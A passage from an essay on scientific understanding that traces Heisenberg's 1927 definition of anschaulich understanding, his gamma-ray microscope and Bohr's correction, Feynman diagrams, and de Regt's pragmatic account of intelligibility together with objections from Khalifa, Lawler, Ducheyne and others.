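Heisenberg thought he had found this feature by February 1927, when he was working alone in Copenhagen. He sent a first draft to Pauli as a letter, and the journal received the paper in March. John Wheeler and Wojciech Zurek translated it into English as Heisenberg, *The Physical Content of Quantum Kinematics and Mechanics*, and NASA published a translation in 1983 as Heisenberg (1927), *The Actual Content of Quantum Theoretical Kinematics and Mechanics*. "Physical" and "Actual" both translate *anschaulich*.

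The paper opens by defining *anschaulich* understanding. We believe we understand a physical theory in this sense when we can see what it implies qualitatively for experiments in all simple cases, without working out exact numbers, and have made sure that applying it never leads to a contradiction.

How far this departs from Schrödinger depends on the English words one chooses. The philosopher Dong Luo quotes yet another version, which Luo (2023), in *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, uses to discuss de Regt's account. The versions of the opening sentence compare as follows:

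| Version | What we have | What we can do with the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Heisenberg, translated by Wheeler and Zurek | understanding of "the physical content" | "see" them |
| Heisenberg, translated for NASA | understanding of a theory "intuitively" | "qualitatively imagine" them |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | "anschaulich understanding" | "grasp" them |
| Luo | understanding, with the German phrase in brackets | "think through" them |

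"Physical content" makes the sentence about how theories connect with experiment. That is part of what Heisenberg meant, but an English reader would never guess that he was claiming Schrödinger's word for his own use. "Intuitively" preserves the link to that dispute but suggests a flash of insight that bypasses reasoning. Hilgevoord and Uffink consider it the best single translation, but warn against reading it that way. "Imagine" is the most misleading, since it seems to bring back the mental image. Heisenberg's verb was *denken*, to think, so "think through" comes closest. On that reading, the definition describes an ability that someone who never forms a mental image could have.

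His own example supports this reading. Einstein had proposed that space might be closed, meaning finite but without an edge. The surface of the earth is like this in two dimensions. Circles drawn around the north pole grow until they reach the equator, then shrink to a point at the south pole. Spheres behave the same way in a closed three-dimensional space. If you could keep inflating a balloon around yourself, its surface would grow to a maximum and then shrink to a point at the far end of the universe. A traveller who kept going straight ahead would eventually return home from the opposite direction, and the angles of a very large triangle would add up to more than 180 degrees.

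Nobody can visualise such a space as a whole, because that would mean looking at it from a fourth dimension. But anyone who has followed the last paragraph can say what would happen to travellers, balloons and triangles. These consequences are consistent with one another and contradict only everyday ideas about space, which Heisenberg thought we have no logical or observational grounds for extending to cosmic distances. If a person imagines anything here, it is the outcome of an experiment. This also answers Schrödinger's letter to Wien, though Heisenberg did not put it this way. The experiments take place in ordinary space and time, so a theory that predicts their results is already connected with the rest of our thinking.

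Heisenberg's definition, like Boltzmann's, replaces resemblance with an ability, but it requires more than correct prediction. A clerk who has learned to multiply matrices could calculate hydrogen's spectrum to six decimal places, yet have no idea before calculating whether a stronger nucleus would make the atom larger or smaller. By Heisenberg's definition, the clerk does not understand the theory.

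### The gamma-ray microscope

To show that quantum mechanics met his definition, Heisenberg had to explain what words such as "position" and "path" mean for an electron. He held that "the position of the electron" means something only if one can specify an experiment to measure it, and gave the example of measuring it with a microscope.

An ordinary microscope cannot follow an electron around its orbit. Light reveals details only down to roughly its own wavelength. Visible light has a wavelength of about 500 nm, while a hydrogen atom is about 0.1 nm across. Seeing the electron's path would require a much shorter wavelength, say 0.01 nm. Nobody had a microscope that used such light, but no law of physics seemed to forbid one.

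Light arrives in separate quanta, called photons, and the energy of each is 1,240 eV divided by the wavelength in nanometres. At 0.01 nm this is about 124,000 eV, while freeing the electron from a hydrogen atom takes only 13.6 eV. The electron doesn't absorb all of the photon's energy, but if the photon bounces off at a right angle, the electron gains about 24,000 eV, some 1,800 times the energy needed to free it. Dimming the lamp doesn't help, because a dimmer lamp emits fewer photons of the same energy. Photons below 13.6 eV wouldn't free the electron, but their wavelengths are above 91 nm, too long for the image to show which side of the nucleus the electron was on.

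So the first photon shows where the electron is and knocks it out of the atom. A path is a series of successive positions, and this measurement gives only one. Heisenberg concluded that the phrase "1*s* orbit", which physicists used for the lowest level of hydrogen, has no meaning. One can still repeat the measurement on many hydrogen atoms, each in its lowest state, and plot all the positions together. The dots form a ball-shaped cloud, with about a third of them within 0.053 nm of the nucleus, and the theory predicts how dense the cloud is at each distance. Born had already proposed that Schrödinger's wave describes the probability of finding the electron at each place.

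The word "orbit" becomes useful again for large atoms. Heisenberg considered an atom at level 1,000, where the old orbit would be about a tenth of a millimetre across. Infrared light with a wavelength of a hundredth of a millimetre can locate the electron in such an atom, and its collision with the electron shifts the atom only to some level between about 950 and 1,050. Repeated measurements will give positions roughly along an orbit, which Heisenberg wrote "comes into being only when we observe it."

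He drew a general rule from the microscope. The shorter the wavelength, the more precisely one learns the electron's position, but the harder the electron recoils and the less one knows about its momentum. The product of the two uncertainties is about *h*. If an electron is located to within 0.01 nm, its speed is uncertain by roughly 70,000 kilometres per second, over thirty times the typical speed of an electron in hydrogen. Heisenberg saw this as the meaning of the strange rule for *pq* − *qp*. Since no experiment fixes both quantities exactly, physicists can keep using the words "position" and "momentum" for atoms without contradicting the mathematics.

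### Bohr's correction

Bohr noticed a mistake in Heisenberg's paper after it had gone to the journal. A hard collision with a photon does not by itself make the electron's momentum uncertain. If you knew the photon's direction before and after the collision, you could work out the electron's recoil and subtract it.

The uncertainty comes from the lens. Van Dyck (2004), in *The Roles of One Thought Experiment in Interpreting Quantum Mechanics*, works through the corrected argument. Light from the electron enters the lens in a cone. If the edge of the cone makes an angle ε with the axis, the microscope can locate the electron to within λ/(2 sin ε), where λ is the wavelength, so a wide lens gives a sharper image. But the photon may have taken any direction within the cone, so its sideways momentum, and therefore the electron's recoil, is uncertain by 2*h* sin ε/λ. The product of the two uncertainties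 is *h*, whatever the lens or the wavelength.

With light of 0.01 nm and an angle of 30 degrees, for example, the position is uncertain by 0.01 nm and the sideways momentum by *h*/λ. Narrowing the cone to 3 degrees makes the momentum about ten times more certain, but the position is then uncertain by about 0.1 nm, the width of the whole atom. The argument requires waves to explain why a narrow lens blurs the image and particles to explain the recoil, but Heisenberg had wanted to do without waves. He acknowledged the correction in a note added in proof, and in June 1927 he told Einstein, in a letter in the Einstein Papers, that Bohr had found a few essential errors in the paper. Van Dyck mentions that Heisenberg had nearly failed his doctoral examination in 1923 because he could not answer questions about the resolving power of microscopes.

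The mistake is awkward for his definition of understanding. Heisenberg had seen the right qualitative consequence in a simple case, but partly for the wrong reason, and his qualitative condition requires only that a person can tell what will happen. A representationalist would say that Bohr understood the microscope better than Heisenberg did, even though they expected the same result. A pragmatist could agree, but would have to point to another case in which Heisenberg would have gone wrong. His original argument provides one, because it implies that an observer could reduce the recoil only by using longer waves, when narrowing the lens also works.

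Even the corrected argument doesn't prove that an electron has no path. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one can measure an electron's momentum very precisely, then its position, and calculate where it was in between more precisely than the uncertainty rule seems to allow. Heisenberg conceded this in lectures in Chicago, but replied that such knowledge of the past doesn't help predict the future, and that whether one calls it real is a matter of taste. His claim that the orbit is meaningless therefore depends on his principle that words get their meaning from measurements, which few philosophers of physics accept today. Louis de Broglie and David Bohm developed a theory in which every electron always has a definite position, and its predictions agree with those of ordinary quantum mechanics. But their theory doesn't restore the old orbit. In its simplest version, the electron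 in a hydrogen atom at its lowest energy level stands still.

### Does the microscope bring a picture back?

Heisenberg's microscope argument involves things one can draw, such as a lens, a cone of light and a photon that bounces off an electron, so it probably doesn't show that physicists can do without pictures. According to the summary of the book chapter *Heisenberg, Bohr, Robertson, and the Uncertainty Principle*, he had set out to remove pictures of particles and waves from the theory of the atom, but by February 1927 he felt the need for "at least some form of 'visualizability'".

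The drawing, however, shows a measurement. It does not show what the electron does when nobody is looking at it, which is what Schrödinger wanted to know. It is also not a single picture of parts moving in space and time, since the light has to be a wave in the lens and a particle in the collision. Bohr accepted this and gave up the idea that either the wave picture or the particle picture corresponds literally to reality. On his view, which he called complementarity, we need both pictures, and the experimental arrangement determines which one applies.

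Some critics have dismissed the microscope as a fallacy because it takes its formula for the blurring from classical optics. Heisenberg said in 1975 that his thought experiments had been trivial, since any observation that obeys quantum theory must give results that agree with the theory. Van Dyck defends the microscope with an idea from the historian Thomas Kuhn, who argued that a thought experiment can show where our concepts don't fit the world by putting together facts we already know. Physicists in 1927 knew about the blurring and the recoil. The microscope showed them that the two together rule out any experiment in which an electron has both an exact position and an exact momentum, so they were free to use these concepts more loosely. This seems to describe what the argument achieved better than calling it a derivation does.

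*Space-time Visualisation and the Intelligibility of Physical Theories* (de Regt, 2001) builds on Heisenberg's definition and concludes that visualising a theory is an important tool for making it intelligible, but not a necessary condition. The history supports the claim that visualisation is important more strongly than the claim that it isn't necessary. Heisenberg's definition doesn't mention images, but he met it with the help of a drawing, and the quantum mechanics that students learn today combines his matrices with Schrödinger's waves. Pauli had predicted that physicists would find matrix mechanics intelligible once they got used to it, but they never had to test this because they soon had the waves as well.

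A textbook argument uses the uncertainty rule to explain the size of atoms without requiring a picture of what the electron is doing. The nucleus pulls the electron inwards, but confining the electron more tightly makes its momentum less certain, which means that on average it moves faster. Halving the radius doubles the energy of attraction but quadruples the energy of motion. In hydrogen at its normal size, these energies are −27.2 and 13.6 eV, a total of −13.6. At half the size they would be −54.4 and 54.4, a total of zero, and at twice the size −13.6 and 3.4, a total of −10.2. The normal size has the lowest total energy, so the atom neither collapses nor swells. From the same reasoning, the clerk can work out that a stronger nucleus makes a smaller atom.

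### Spinning electrons and Feynman diagrams

Pictures kept helping physicists even when physicists knew they were wrong. In 1925 George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit proposed that the electron spins like a top. A spinning charge is a small magnet, which explained why many spectral lines are actually pairs of lines close together. The yellow light of sodium consists of two lines 0.6 nm apart because the magnet can point in two directions with slightly different energies. In April 1926 Heisenberg and Jordan used spin and matrix mechanics to explain the fine structure of hydrogen and the splitting of spectral lines in a magnetic field, both old problems.

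But the electron cannot be a little spinning ball. In his 1927 paper Heisenberg put its radius at no more than 10⁻¹² centimetres. By ordinary mechanics, the surface of a solid ball of that size with the electron's mass and spin would move at almost fifty times the speed of light, and a smaller ball would have to turn even faster. If its charge and mass were spread out in the same way, the ball would also be only half as strong a magnet as the electron. The rigid dumbbell was a good description of nitrogen at room temperature, but the spinning ball is not a good description of an electron under any conditions. Yet it correctly suggests that electrons are magnets, that their spin adds to the rotation of the atom, and that a magnetic field will split the spectral lines. Einstein wrote in August 1926 that there could be no doubt about the spinning electron, but there was little hope for the time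 being of understanding "its necessity from the inside".

Richard Feynman's diagrams, published in 1949, are harder to classify. Physicists use them in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. In the simplest diagram of two electrons repelling each other, two lines approach, a wavy line passes between them, and the two lines move apart. The diagram looks like a picture of one electron throwing a photon to the other, but it is also shorthand for a calculation. Each line and corner stands for a mathematical factor, and to find the probability of the process, physicists add up the contributions of all the diagrams with the same particles going in and coming out. Each additional photon makes the contribution roughly a hundred times smaller, so a few diagrams are usually enough.

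The picture is false if taken literally. The lines look like definite paths, which electrons don't have in quantum mechanics. Bohr raised this objection when he first saw them. The photon in the middle is "virtual", meaning that no detector could detect it. Weingarten (2025) reports in *Understanding Particle Interactions with Feynman Diagrams* that the standard view among philosophers of physics is that no single diagram represents a physical process, although physicists often use single diagrams to talk about particles without calculating anything.

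In *Picturing Feynman Diagrams and the Epistemology of Understanding*, Meynell (2018) argues that Feynman diagrams are pictures as well as calculating devices, and that they give understanding as pictures. One of her examples is Feynman's treatment of the positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart. Suppose an electron and a positron appear together, and the positron soon meets another electron and both vanish. There are three particles for a short time, and one before and after. Feynman drew this as a single zigzag line, on which the positron is an electron travelling backwards in time. He compared the physicist to a bombardier flying low over a road who suddenly sees three roads, and realises when two of them join and disappear that he has passed over a switchback.

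In a letter to his friend Ted Welton, written about a year before he first presented the diagrams, Feynman said that by understanding he meant "nothing deep or accurate", just being able to "see some of the qualitative consequences of the equations" without solving them in detail. This is almost exactly Heisenberg's qualitative condition, but Feynman thought the way to meet it was to make up pictures. He had found, as Maxwell had with his mechanisms, that many different pictures can lead to the same equations, and he wanted to try as many as he could. A picture might turn out to be "entirely haywire", he wrote, "yet for a while it helps".

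Meynell also relies on a more doubtful case. In the 1950s physicists drew similar diagrams for the forces inside the atomic nucleus. These forces are so strong that adding lines to a diagram makes its contribution larger instead of smaller, so the calculations behind the diagrams no longer worked, but physicists kept drawing them. Meynell takes this as evidence that the pictures were useful in their own right, and allows that they gave a thin kind of understanding even if they were substantially false. It seems more accurate to say they gave physicists ideas rather than understanding. With the positron, physicists can check what the picture suggests against the equations. Without such a check, they can't tell whether the consequences they see in a diagram follow from the theory or only from the drawing.

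### "Nobody understands quantum mechanics"

Feynman also said, in a 1964 lecture at Cornell University, that he could safely say nobody really understands quantum mechanics, and many physicists still agree. This looks like a serious objection to Heisenberg's definition. Physicists can tell in a great many cases what quantum mechanics implies for an experiment, and they use it to design lasers and medical scanners. If that is understanding, then Feynman did understand quantum mechanics and was wrong to say that nobody does.

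De Regt, whose modern account generalises Heisenberg's qualitative condition, replies that Feynman meant that even experts have trouble seeing how one can understand the world if quantum mechanics is true. De Regt thinks experts do understand the theory itself, since students fail examinations for lacking an understanding that their teachers have. Luo objects that this reply doesn't fit the rest of de Regt's account. De Regt also holds that someone understands a phenomenon if they can explain it with an intelligible theory that agrees with experiment and with itself, and that physicists have explained a wide variety of quantum phenomena in this way. On this account, physicists understand both the theory and the phenomena, so it is unclear what remains for them to be puzzled about. Luo asks what interpretations of quantum mechanics are then for, considers several answers and finds none satisfactory.

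The most promising answer is that using a theory differs from interpreting it. An interpretation is an account of what the world would have to be like for the theory to work as it does. According to the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. De Broglie and Bohm's theory has one world, in which waves guide particles along definite paths. An engineer who designs a laser needs neither account to explain why it emits red light or to predict what will happen if she changes the gas. She can therefore understand why the laser emits red light without understanding what the world must be like for the theory to work.

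This answer is a problem for the pragmatic account, though. If the engineer still lacks some understanding of the world that no amount of skill with the theory would supply, then understanding is more than an ability to use theories. A pragmatist could reply that she lacks nothing, and that nobody needs to ask the question interpretations are meant to answer. Heisenberg was close to this view in 1927, when he called speculation about a real world behind the observations "fruitless and senseless". But Pauli's idea that physicists only needed to get used to the theory has not held up well here. After a century, many who use it every day still say that they don't understand it.

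Heisenberg's second condition, that applying the theory must never lead to a contradiction, may explain why. In his paper he used two rules for how an electron's wave changes. Between measurements it spreads out smoothly, as the equation requires, and at each measurement it shrinks back to a small region. But a microscope is also made of atoms, so the equation should apply to the measurement too, and the equation alone never singles out one result. Physicists know from experience when to switch rules, and their predictions are correct. The interpretations of quantum mechanics are in large part about whether this need to switch is an internal contradiction. If it is, quantum mechanics fails Heisenberg's second condition, and Feynman's remark is true by Heisenberg's own standard.

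## How does the modern pragmatic account test for understanding?

Heisenberg wrote his definition of understanding for one disputed theory. De Regt and Dieks (2005), in *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, turned his qualitative condition into a general test for scientific theories, and de Regt built a full account around it in his 2017 book. They wanted a test that would fit the whole history of physics. Some philosophers hold that science gives understanding by showing what causes what, and others that it does so by bringing many facts under a few principles. De Regt and Dieks think either can work, as long as the scientists concerned can use the theory.

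De Regt supports this with an imaginary oracle that gives the same correct predictions as a good theory but never shows how it arrives at them. In a passage quoted in *Understanding Physics* (2021), he holds that scientists would not be satisfied with it and "need to open the black box" to see where the predictions come from. The oracle would let people predict everything the theory does, but de Regt's pragmatic account requires the scientist to have the skill. If Marta's nephew memorised the card with 3.5 billion lines, he would be consulting an oracle. He would meet Boltzmann's definition but not de Regt's, because he couldn't work out any of the lines himself.

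Höhl explains in *Scientific Understanding* that De Regt also separates understanding a phenomenon from understanding a theory. People understand a phenomenon when they have an adequate explanation of it, and they understand a theory when they can use it. They need to understand the theory to build the explanation.

Applying a theory to a real system takes skill. By Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration. To apply this to a grandfather clock, somebody has to work out which forces act on the pendulum and decide to ignore air drag, friction at the pivot and any change in the rod's length. They have no rule for deciding what to ignore. A clockmaker who wants to know why the clock runs slow in summer has to include the rod's expansion, since a steel rod that warms by 10°C lengthens enough to make the clock lose about five seconds a day. Ducheyne, in *Understanding (in) Newton's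 Argument for Universal Gravitation*, stresses the account's point that applying a theory is usually not a matter of following an algorithm, so a scientist can have the right theory and still be unable to explain anything with it.

### Intelligibility and the two criteria

De Regt defines a theory's intelligibility as the value scientists attach to the "cluster of qualities" that help them use it. According to Lawler, in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, the most important of these qualities are that one can visualise the theory, that it appeals to causes, and that it unifies different phenomena. None of these is required, including visualisability.

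A theory's qualities help only people with the skills to use them. Newton proved the results of his *Principia* with geometrical diagrams, which suited readers trained in geometry. Most physics students today use the same theory fluently in the language of calculus, but they would struggle with Newton's proofs, so the theory is barely intelligible to them in its geometrical form.

De Regt counts a theory as intelligible to someone if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without "performing exact calculations". He calls this criterion CIT₁ and leaves room for other criteria of intelligibility. Under a further criterion, CUP, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. De Regt's representationalist opponents object mainly that CUP doesn't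 require the theory to be true.

Lawler points out that CUP requires an explanation to exist but doesn't require anybody to have it. An explanation in a manuscript that nobody has read would satisfy the wording. De Regt writes mostly about scientific communities, so presumably enough members must have the explanation, but it is unclear how many. He also holds that understanding comes in degrees, but both criteria are all-or-nothing.

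### Heating and squeezing a gas

The pressure of a gas illustrates what passing the test involves. According to the theory, the air in a sealed, rigid can consists of a huge number of tiny molecules that fly about at random and bounce off the walls. NASA's *kinetic theory of gasses* explains that each molecule that hits a wall passes on some momentum, and that these small pushes add up to a measurable force. Applying the theory even this far takes some skill, because one has to judge that gravity and the forces between molecules don't matter here, and connect the needle of a pressure gauge with something in the model.

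Heating the can on a stove makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder. They also cross the can in less time, so they hit more often. If they moved twice as fast, they would hit twice as hard and twice as often, so the pressure would be four times as high. To work this out, a student has to trace all the effects of a single change through the model. A student who thinks only of the harder hits will correctly predict that the pressure rises but underestimate by how much.

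Squeezing the air raises its pressure because the molecules hit each patch of wall more often, though no harder. Suppose a piston replaces the lid and moves in until the air has half its original volume, slowly enough for the air to lose heat to the room and stay at the same temperature. The molecules that bounce between the piston and the bottom have half as far to travel, so they hit twice as often. The side walls take as many hits as before, but on half the area. The pressure therefore doubles everywhere. The skill is to keep one thing fixed, the speed of the molecules, while changing another, the volume.

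If one pushes the piston in quickly, the pressure more than doubles. Molecules bounce off the advancing piston faster than they arrived, like a ball off a moving racket, and the air has no time to lose the extra heat. The same heating warms a bicycle pump. To predict the larger rise in pressure, one has to notice that the previous result depended on pushing the piston slowly. The amounts do require a calculation. With the ratio of specific heats of 1.4 that Boltzmann's dumbbell gives, halving the volume of air at 20 degrees Celsius raises the pressure about 2.6 times and the temperature to about 113 degrees.

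Textbooks such as OpenStax's give the exact formula as *PV* = ⅓*Nmv*², where *P* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *N* the number of molecules, *m* the mass of each and *v*² the average of their squared speeds. Reasoning about molecules hitting the walls yields everything except the factor of a third, which is due to the three directions of space and takes a more careful argument. Ducheyne reports that, according to de Regt and Dieks, this kind of grasp comes before the detailed calculation and guides it. Someone who has it will know which calculation to do, and will be suspicious if a mistake in the algebra implies that the pressure falls when the can gets hot.

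### Knowing a solution without solving

Physicists have described this ability themselves. In a passage quoted in the blog post *physics by seat of pants* (2009), Feynman warns that understanding the equations of physics inside out mathematically does not guarantee understanding physics. He credits Paul Dirac with a better standard, that one understands an equation if one can figure out the characteristics of its solution without solving it. Feynman adds that physical understanding is "imprecise and inexact" but that no physicist can do without it. Dirac's remark is known second-hand, and Today in Science History gives a slightly different wording.

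A cooling cup of coffee is a simple example. To a good approximation, its temperature *T* changes at the rate −*k*(*T* − *R*), where *R* is the temperature of the room and *k* depends on the cup. The rate is proportional to the temperature gap between the coffee and the room, so the coffee cools fastest at the start and then more and more slowly. It never becomes colder than the room, because the rate is zero when the gap is zero. A better-insulated cup has a smaller *k*, so the same cooling takes longer. The exact solution, *T* = *R* + (*T*₀ − *R*)*e*^(−*kt*), where *T*₀ is the starting temperature and *t* the time, confirms all of this. Someone who had only a printout of the temperature at every second would have more precise information, but would not know how a better-insulated cup would change the cooling.

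Lawler doubts that de Regt's criterion is a proper test. De Regt presents it as a sufficient condition, so people who fail it may still find the theory intelligible in some other way. Lawler also suspects that recognising a theory's consequences is a sign of intelligibility rather than what makes the theory intelligible. Boltzmann's definition had the same problem, but it seems less serious here because de Regt defines intelligibility by what helps people use a theory, and working out its consequences is a large part of using it.

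A more awkward result is that one can pass the test without any idea of what a gas is. The gas law *PV* = *NkT* began as a summary of measurements. Here *k* is a constant of nature and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. Anyone who knows the law can see immediately that heating a sealed can raises the pressure. Lawler notes that the criterion commits de Regt to saying that a mere correlation can provide understanding. In *Experiments and Phenomenological Laws in Scientific Understanding*, Zhao and Wang argue that he should go further and accept that experiments and laws of this sort can give explanatory understanding without any theory.

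A pragmatist might handle this by considering the quick push on the piston. The gas law alone doesn't imply that the air will heat up, because it relates pressure, volume and temperature without settling which of them will change. Someone who thinks about molecules and a moving piston can see that the air will heat up. The pragmatist can therefore say that the gas law gives some understanding and the molecular theory gives more, because it lets people answer more questions.

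### Wilkenfeld's version

De Regt's account requires a theory, whereas Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, requires only something in the person's mind. Wilkenfeld starts from the idea that understanding a thing has to do with being able to manipulate it. He argues that understanding is mental, so it can require only mental manipulation. He proposes that a person understands an object if they have a mental representation of it that they could modify in small ways, so that the modified version would let them draw correct inferences about the object or handle it effectively.

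Being able to modify a representation matters when circumstances change. Suppose Ana and Ben both drive from the station to the hospital every day. Ana has memorised a list of turns, and Ben has a rough mental map of the town. When the council closes a bridge, Ben removes it from his map and finds another way round. Ana can cross a line off her list, but the remaining turns won't get her to the hospital.

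This account combines ability with representation. Ben needs a representation of the town, and being able to get to the hospital without one would not count as understanding. But whether his map is good enough depends on what he can do with it, so it may be badly out of scale. The standard also varies with context. In an example of Wilkenfeld's that Kelp retells, a pupil may understand the geography of Scotland when primary school teachers discuss an exam, but not when a committee is choosing a professor of geography. Marta also does better on this account than on de Regt's. Her idea of the boiler is mostly wrong, but if she can adjust that idea when the burner sounds different and act correctly as a result, Wilkenfeld can say that she understands the boiler well enough to keep the tenants warm.

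Kelp objects to this account with the case of a woman who makes up a story about sea-dwelling elephants that happens to be true. He argues that if she were a biology professor, nobody would find it acceptable for her to teach the story, and since lectures are supposed to improve students' understanding, he concludes that the story gives none. But a simpler reason not to teach the story is that she has no evidence for it. Teaching it would be reckless even if students who heard it came, by luck, to understand elephants.

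### Just-so stories and loose theories

The philosopher Kareem Khalifa, who reviewed de Regt's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, worries that CUP lets in just-so stories, explanations made up to fit the facts they explain. Suppose somebody explains the pressure of a gas by the bad temper of its particles. Heat and crowding both annoy them, so they push harder when the gas is heated or compressed. The story is consistent, easy to use, and gives the right answer in both cases. Khalifa finds it hard to see why such an explanation would provide understanding. He thinks de Regt makes the problem worse by treating consistency and agreement with observation as values that scientists may weigh differently, although every explanation must have them to some degree.

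The best reply is to keep asking questions. How much does the pressure rise when the volume is halved? What happens if half the particles are helium? The storyteller can make up answers, but they won't come from the story. De Regt excludes intelligent design, the view that an intelligent being designed living things, on similar grounds. He holds that one cannot use its principles to construct specific explanations that fit the facts.

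Khalifa replies that de Regt accepts psychology and sociology while admitting that they rely on only "loosely circumscribed theoretical principles". Khalifa doesn't think these are obviously better than intelligent design at producing good explanations. This underrates psychology, which has principles with specific consequences, for example that people remember a list longer if they spread their practice over several days. But de Regt does need to say how specific a theory has to be.

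Khalifa also asks what it means for an explanation to be "based on" a theory. It can't mean that the explanation can be deduced from the theory, because scientists simplify in ways that no law prescribes, and de Regt agrees. Nor can it mean that the theory merely inspired the explanation. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring shape after dreaming of a snake biting its tail, but the chemistry of benzene isn't based on snakes. One could say that an explanation is based on a theory if a person who gave up the theory would lose their reason for one of the explanation's steps. Someone who stopped believing in moving molecules, for instance, would have no reason to expect more hits in a smaller space. De Regt doesn't offer this definition, but it fits his view, as Höhl describes it, that an explanation is an argument connecting a phenomenon with accepted background knowledge.

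The test would not show which of two facts explains the other. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow, and one can calculate the height from the shadow as easily as the shadow from the height. Most people would still say that the pole's height explains the shadow's length, and not the reverse. De Regt accepts that in some contexts a shadow explains a height. That is true if a builder chose the height to get the shadow, but it is odd to say of an ordinary flagpole. Khalifa thinks de Regt could have avoided the problem by leaving it to theories of explanation.

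### Huygens and the theory he rejected

Ducheyne tests the account on Newton's theory of gravity, in which every body attracts every other across empty space. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens believed that a body moves only when something pushes it, and he explained weight by fine matter swirling around the earth. Newton's theory therefore lacked the quality Huygens cared about most. Ducheyne argues that scientists can still understand such a theory, both qualitatively and quantitatively. He concludes that de Regt and Dieks ask too much if they require scientists' skills to match the qualities those scientists value in a theory.

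Huygens's work on the shape of the earth supports this. The earth's rotation makes it bulge at the equator and makes things there weigh slightly less, so a pendulum clock runs slower at the equator than at the poles. If gravity pulls everything towards the centre with the same strength, as Huygens assumed, the clock loses about two and a half minutes a day. If every particle of an evenly dense earth attracts every other, as in Newton's theory, the bulge also affects the pull, and the clock loses a little over three minutes. Huygens knew the two theories differed, and he used the clocks from a Dutch East India Company voyage as evidence against Newton's. He could hardly have done this without understanding Newton's theory.

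De Regt told Ducheyne that the criterion covers only the first step in understanding a theory. He could have given a stronger answer, because CIT₁ doesn't mention what anyone values. Huygens could recognise the consequences of Newton's theory, so by this test it was intelligible to him, whatever he thought of attraction at a distance. He lacked only an acceptable explanation of gravity itself, and Newton thought one could wait for that. Newton compared himself to someone who understands how the wheels of a clock depend on one another but doesn't know why the weight that drives them is heavy. The drawback of this answer is that de Regt's definition of intelligibility, which is about what scientists value, and his test, which is about what they can do, may give different results for the same person.

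### Galileo without a theory

Lipton used Galileo's argument about falling bodies to show that people can have understanding without an explanation. Kelp uses the same case against de Regt and Dieks. He holds that following the argument teaches someone that any theory of falling bodies must make acceleration independent of mass, but doesn't give them such a theory. De Regt can't dismiss this as unscientific understanding, since the example comes from the history of science. The case is less of a problem for Wilkenfeld, because the thinker imagines two bodies tied together, sees them alternately as two things and as one, and draws the contradiction from that.

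According to Höhl, de Regt answers objections of this kind by lowering his requirement, so that a theory need not be complete or even explicit, and a collection of principles that guides scientists' work is enough. Galileo's argument depends on such principles, because the tied bodies lead to a contradiction only if weight alone determines how fast a body falls.

An electric field shows why that matters. A charged ball accelerates in the field and an uncharged one does not. If the balls have equal mass and we tie them together, the pair accelerates at half the rate of the charged ball. This is not a contradiction, because the acceleration depends on the charge per unit of mass, and tying the balls together averages it. Galileo's argument therefore leaves open whether gold falls faster than wood, and Newton needed an experiment to rule this out. As Ducheyne recounts, Newton hung two equal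 wooden boxes on eleven-foot cords, filled one with wood, put the same weight of gold in the other, and watched them swing in step for a very long time. He also tried seven other materials, including salt and wheat, and estimated that he would have noticed a difference of less than a thousandth.

Galileo's argument alone therefore gives less understanding of falling bodies than Lipton's example suggests, and that understanding depends on some theory. This is a reasonable defence of de Regt, but it makes Khalifa's objection harder to answer. The looser a theory is allowed to be, the more easily Galileo's argument qualifies, and the harder it is to exclude intelligent design.

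### Whose skills count?

On de Regt's account, the same theory can be intelligible to one group of scientists and not to another. *Understanding Physics* objects that this makes the standard for intelligibility depend on whatever scientists happen to do successfully. It is unclear how many of them must be able to use a theory before it counts as intelligible. If two rival theories each have a group of successful users, the account seems to offer no way to determine which gives more understanding.

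Understanding depends on people's skills, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Whether someone can read a page of Finnish also depends on their skills, and it is still a fact. Astrologers can tell without calculation what the position of Mars is supposed to mean for a marriage, so astrology passes CIT₁ for them. But their explanations don't fit what happens to married people, regardless of the astrologers' skills, so they still don't understand marriages.

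The more serious complaint in *Understanding Physics* is that the account gives physicists no reason to want more than a theory they can use. De Regt distinguishes rules that scientists ought to follow from standards for judging whether a result provides understanding, and he offers only standards. These standards have loosened over time. In 2017 de Regt and Victor Gijsbers dropped the demand for consistency and allowed that people can gain understanding from any theory, model or diagram that they can use and that reliably gives correct predictions, guides practical applications or leads to better science.

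Albert Einstein's first paper on relativity, published in 1905, begins with a case that is hard for such standards. When a magnet moves towards a coil of wire, a current flows, which physicists explained by an electric field around the moving magnet. When the coil moves towards the magnet instead, the same current flows, but physicists explained it by a magnetic force on the moving wire. They could use this theory easily, and it predicted the current correctly. It bothered Einstein that one effect, which depended only on the relative motion of the magnet and the coil, had two different explanations. A pragmatist can reply that his dissatisfaction led to better science, which de Regt and Gijsbers count as a success, but de Regt's criteria still imply that physicists already understood the current in 1904.

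## Why do others say that understanding needs a correct account of the mechanism?

Einstein objected to physicists' account of why current flows in the example of the magnet and the coil, not to their calculation of the current. Defenders of the representational account think scientists often have good reason for such objections, because people can predict a system's behavior very well without understanding why it behaves that way. One of their best-known examples comes from ancient astronomy.

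In 1961 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that the astronomers of Babylonia could forecast eclipses of the moon but lacked an understanding of the heavens. They made their forecasts by arithmetic from long records, and knew, for instance, that eclipses repeat after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years. Toulmin compared them with the early Greek thinkers of Ionia, who wanted to know what eclipses were. Anaximander taught that the sun and moon are openings in hollow wheels full of fire, and that an eclipse happens when something blocks an opening. Nobody could forecast anything with these wheels, but Toulmin held that the Ionians were looking for the understanding that the Babylonians lacked.

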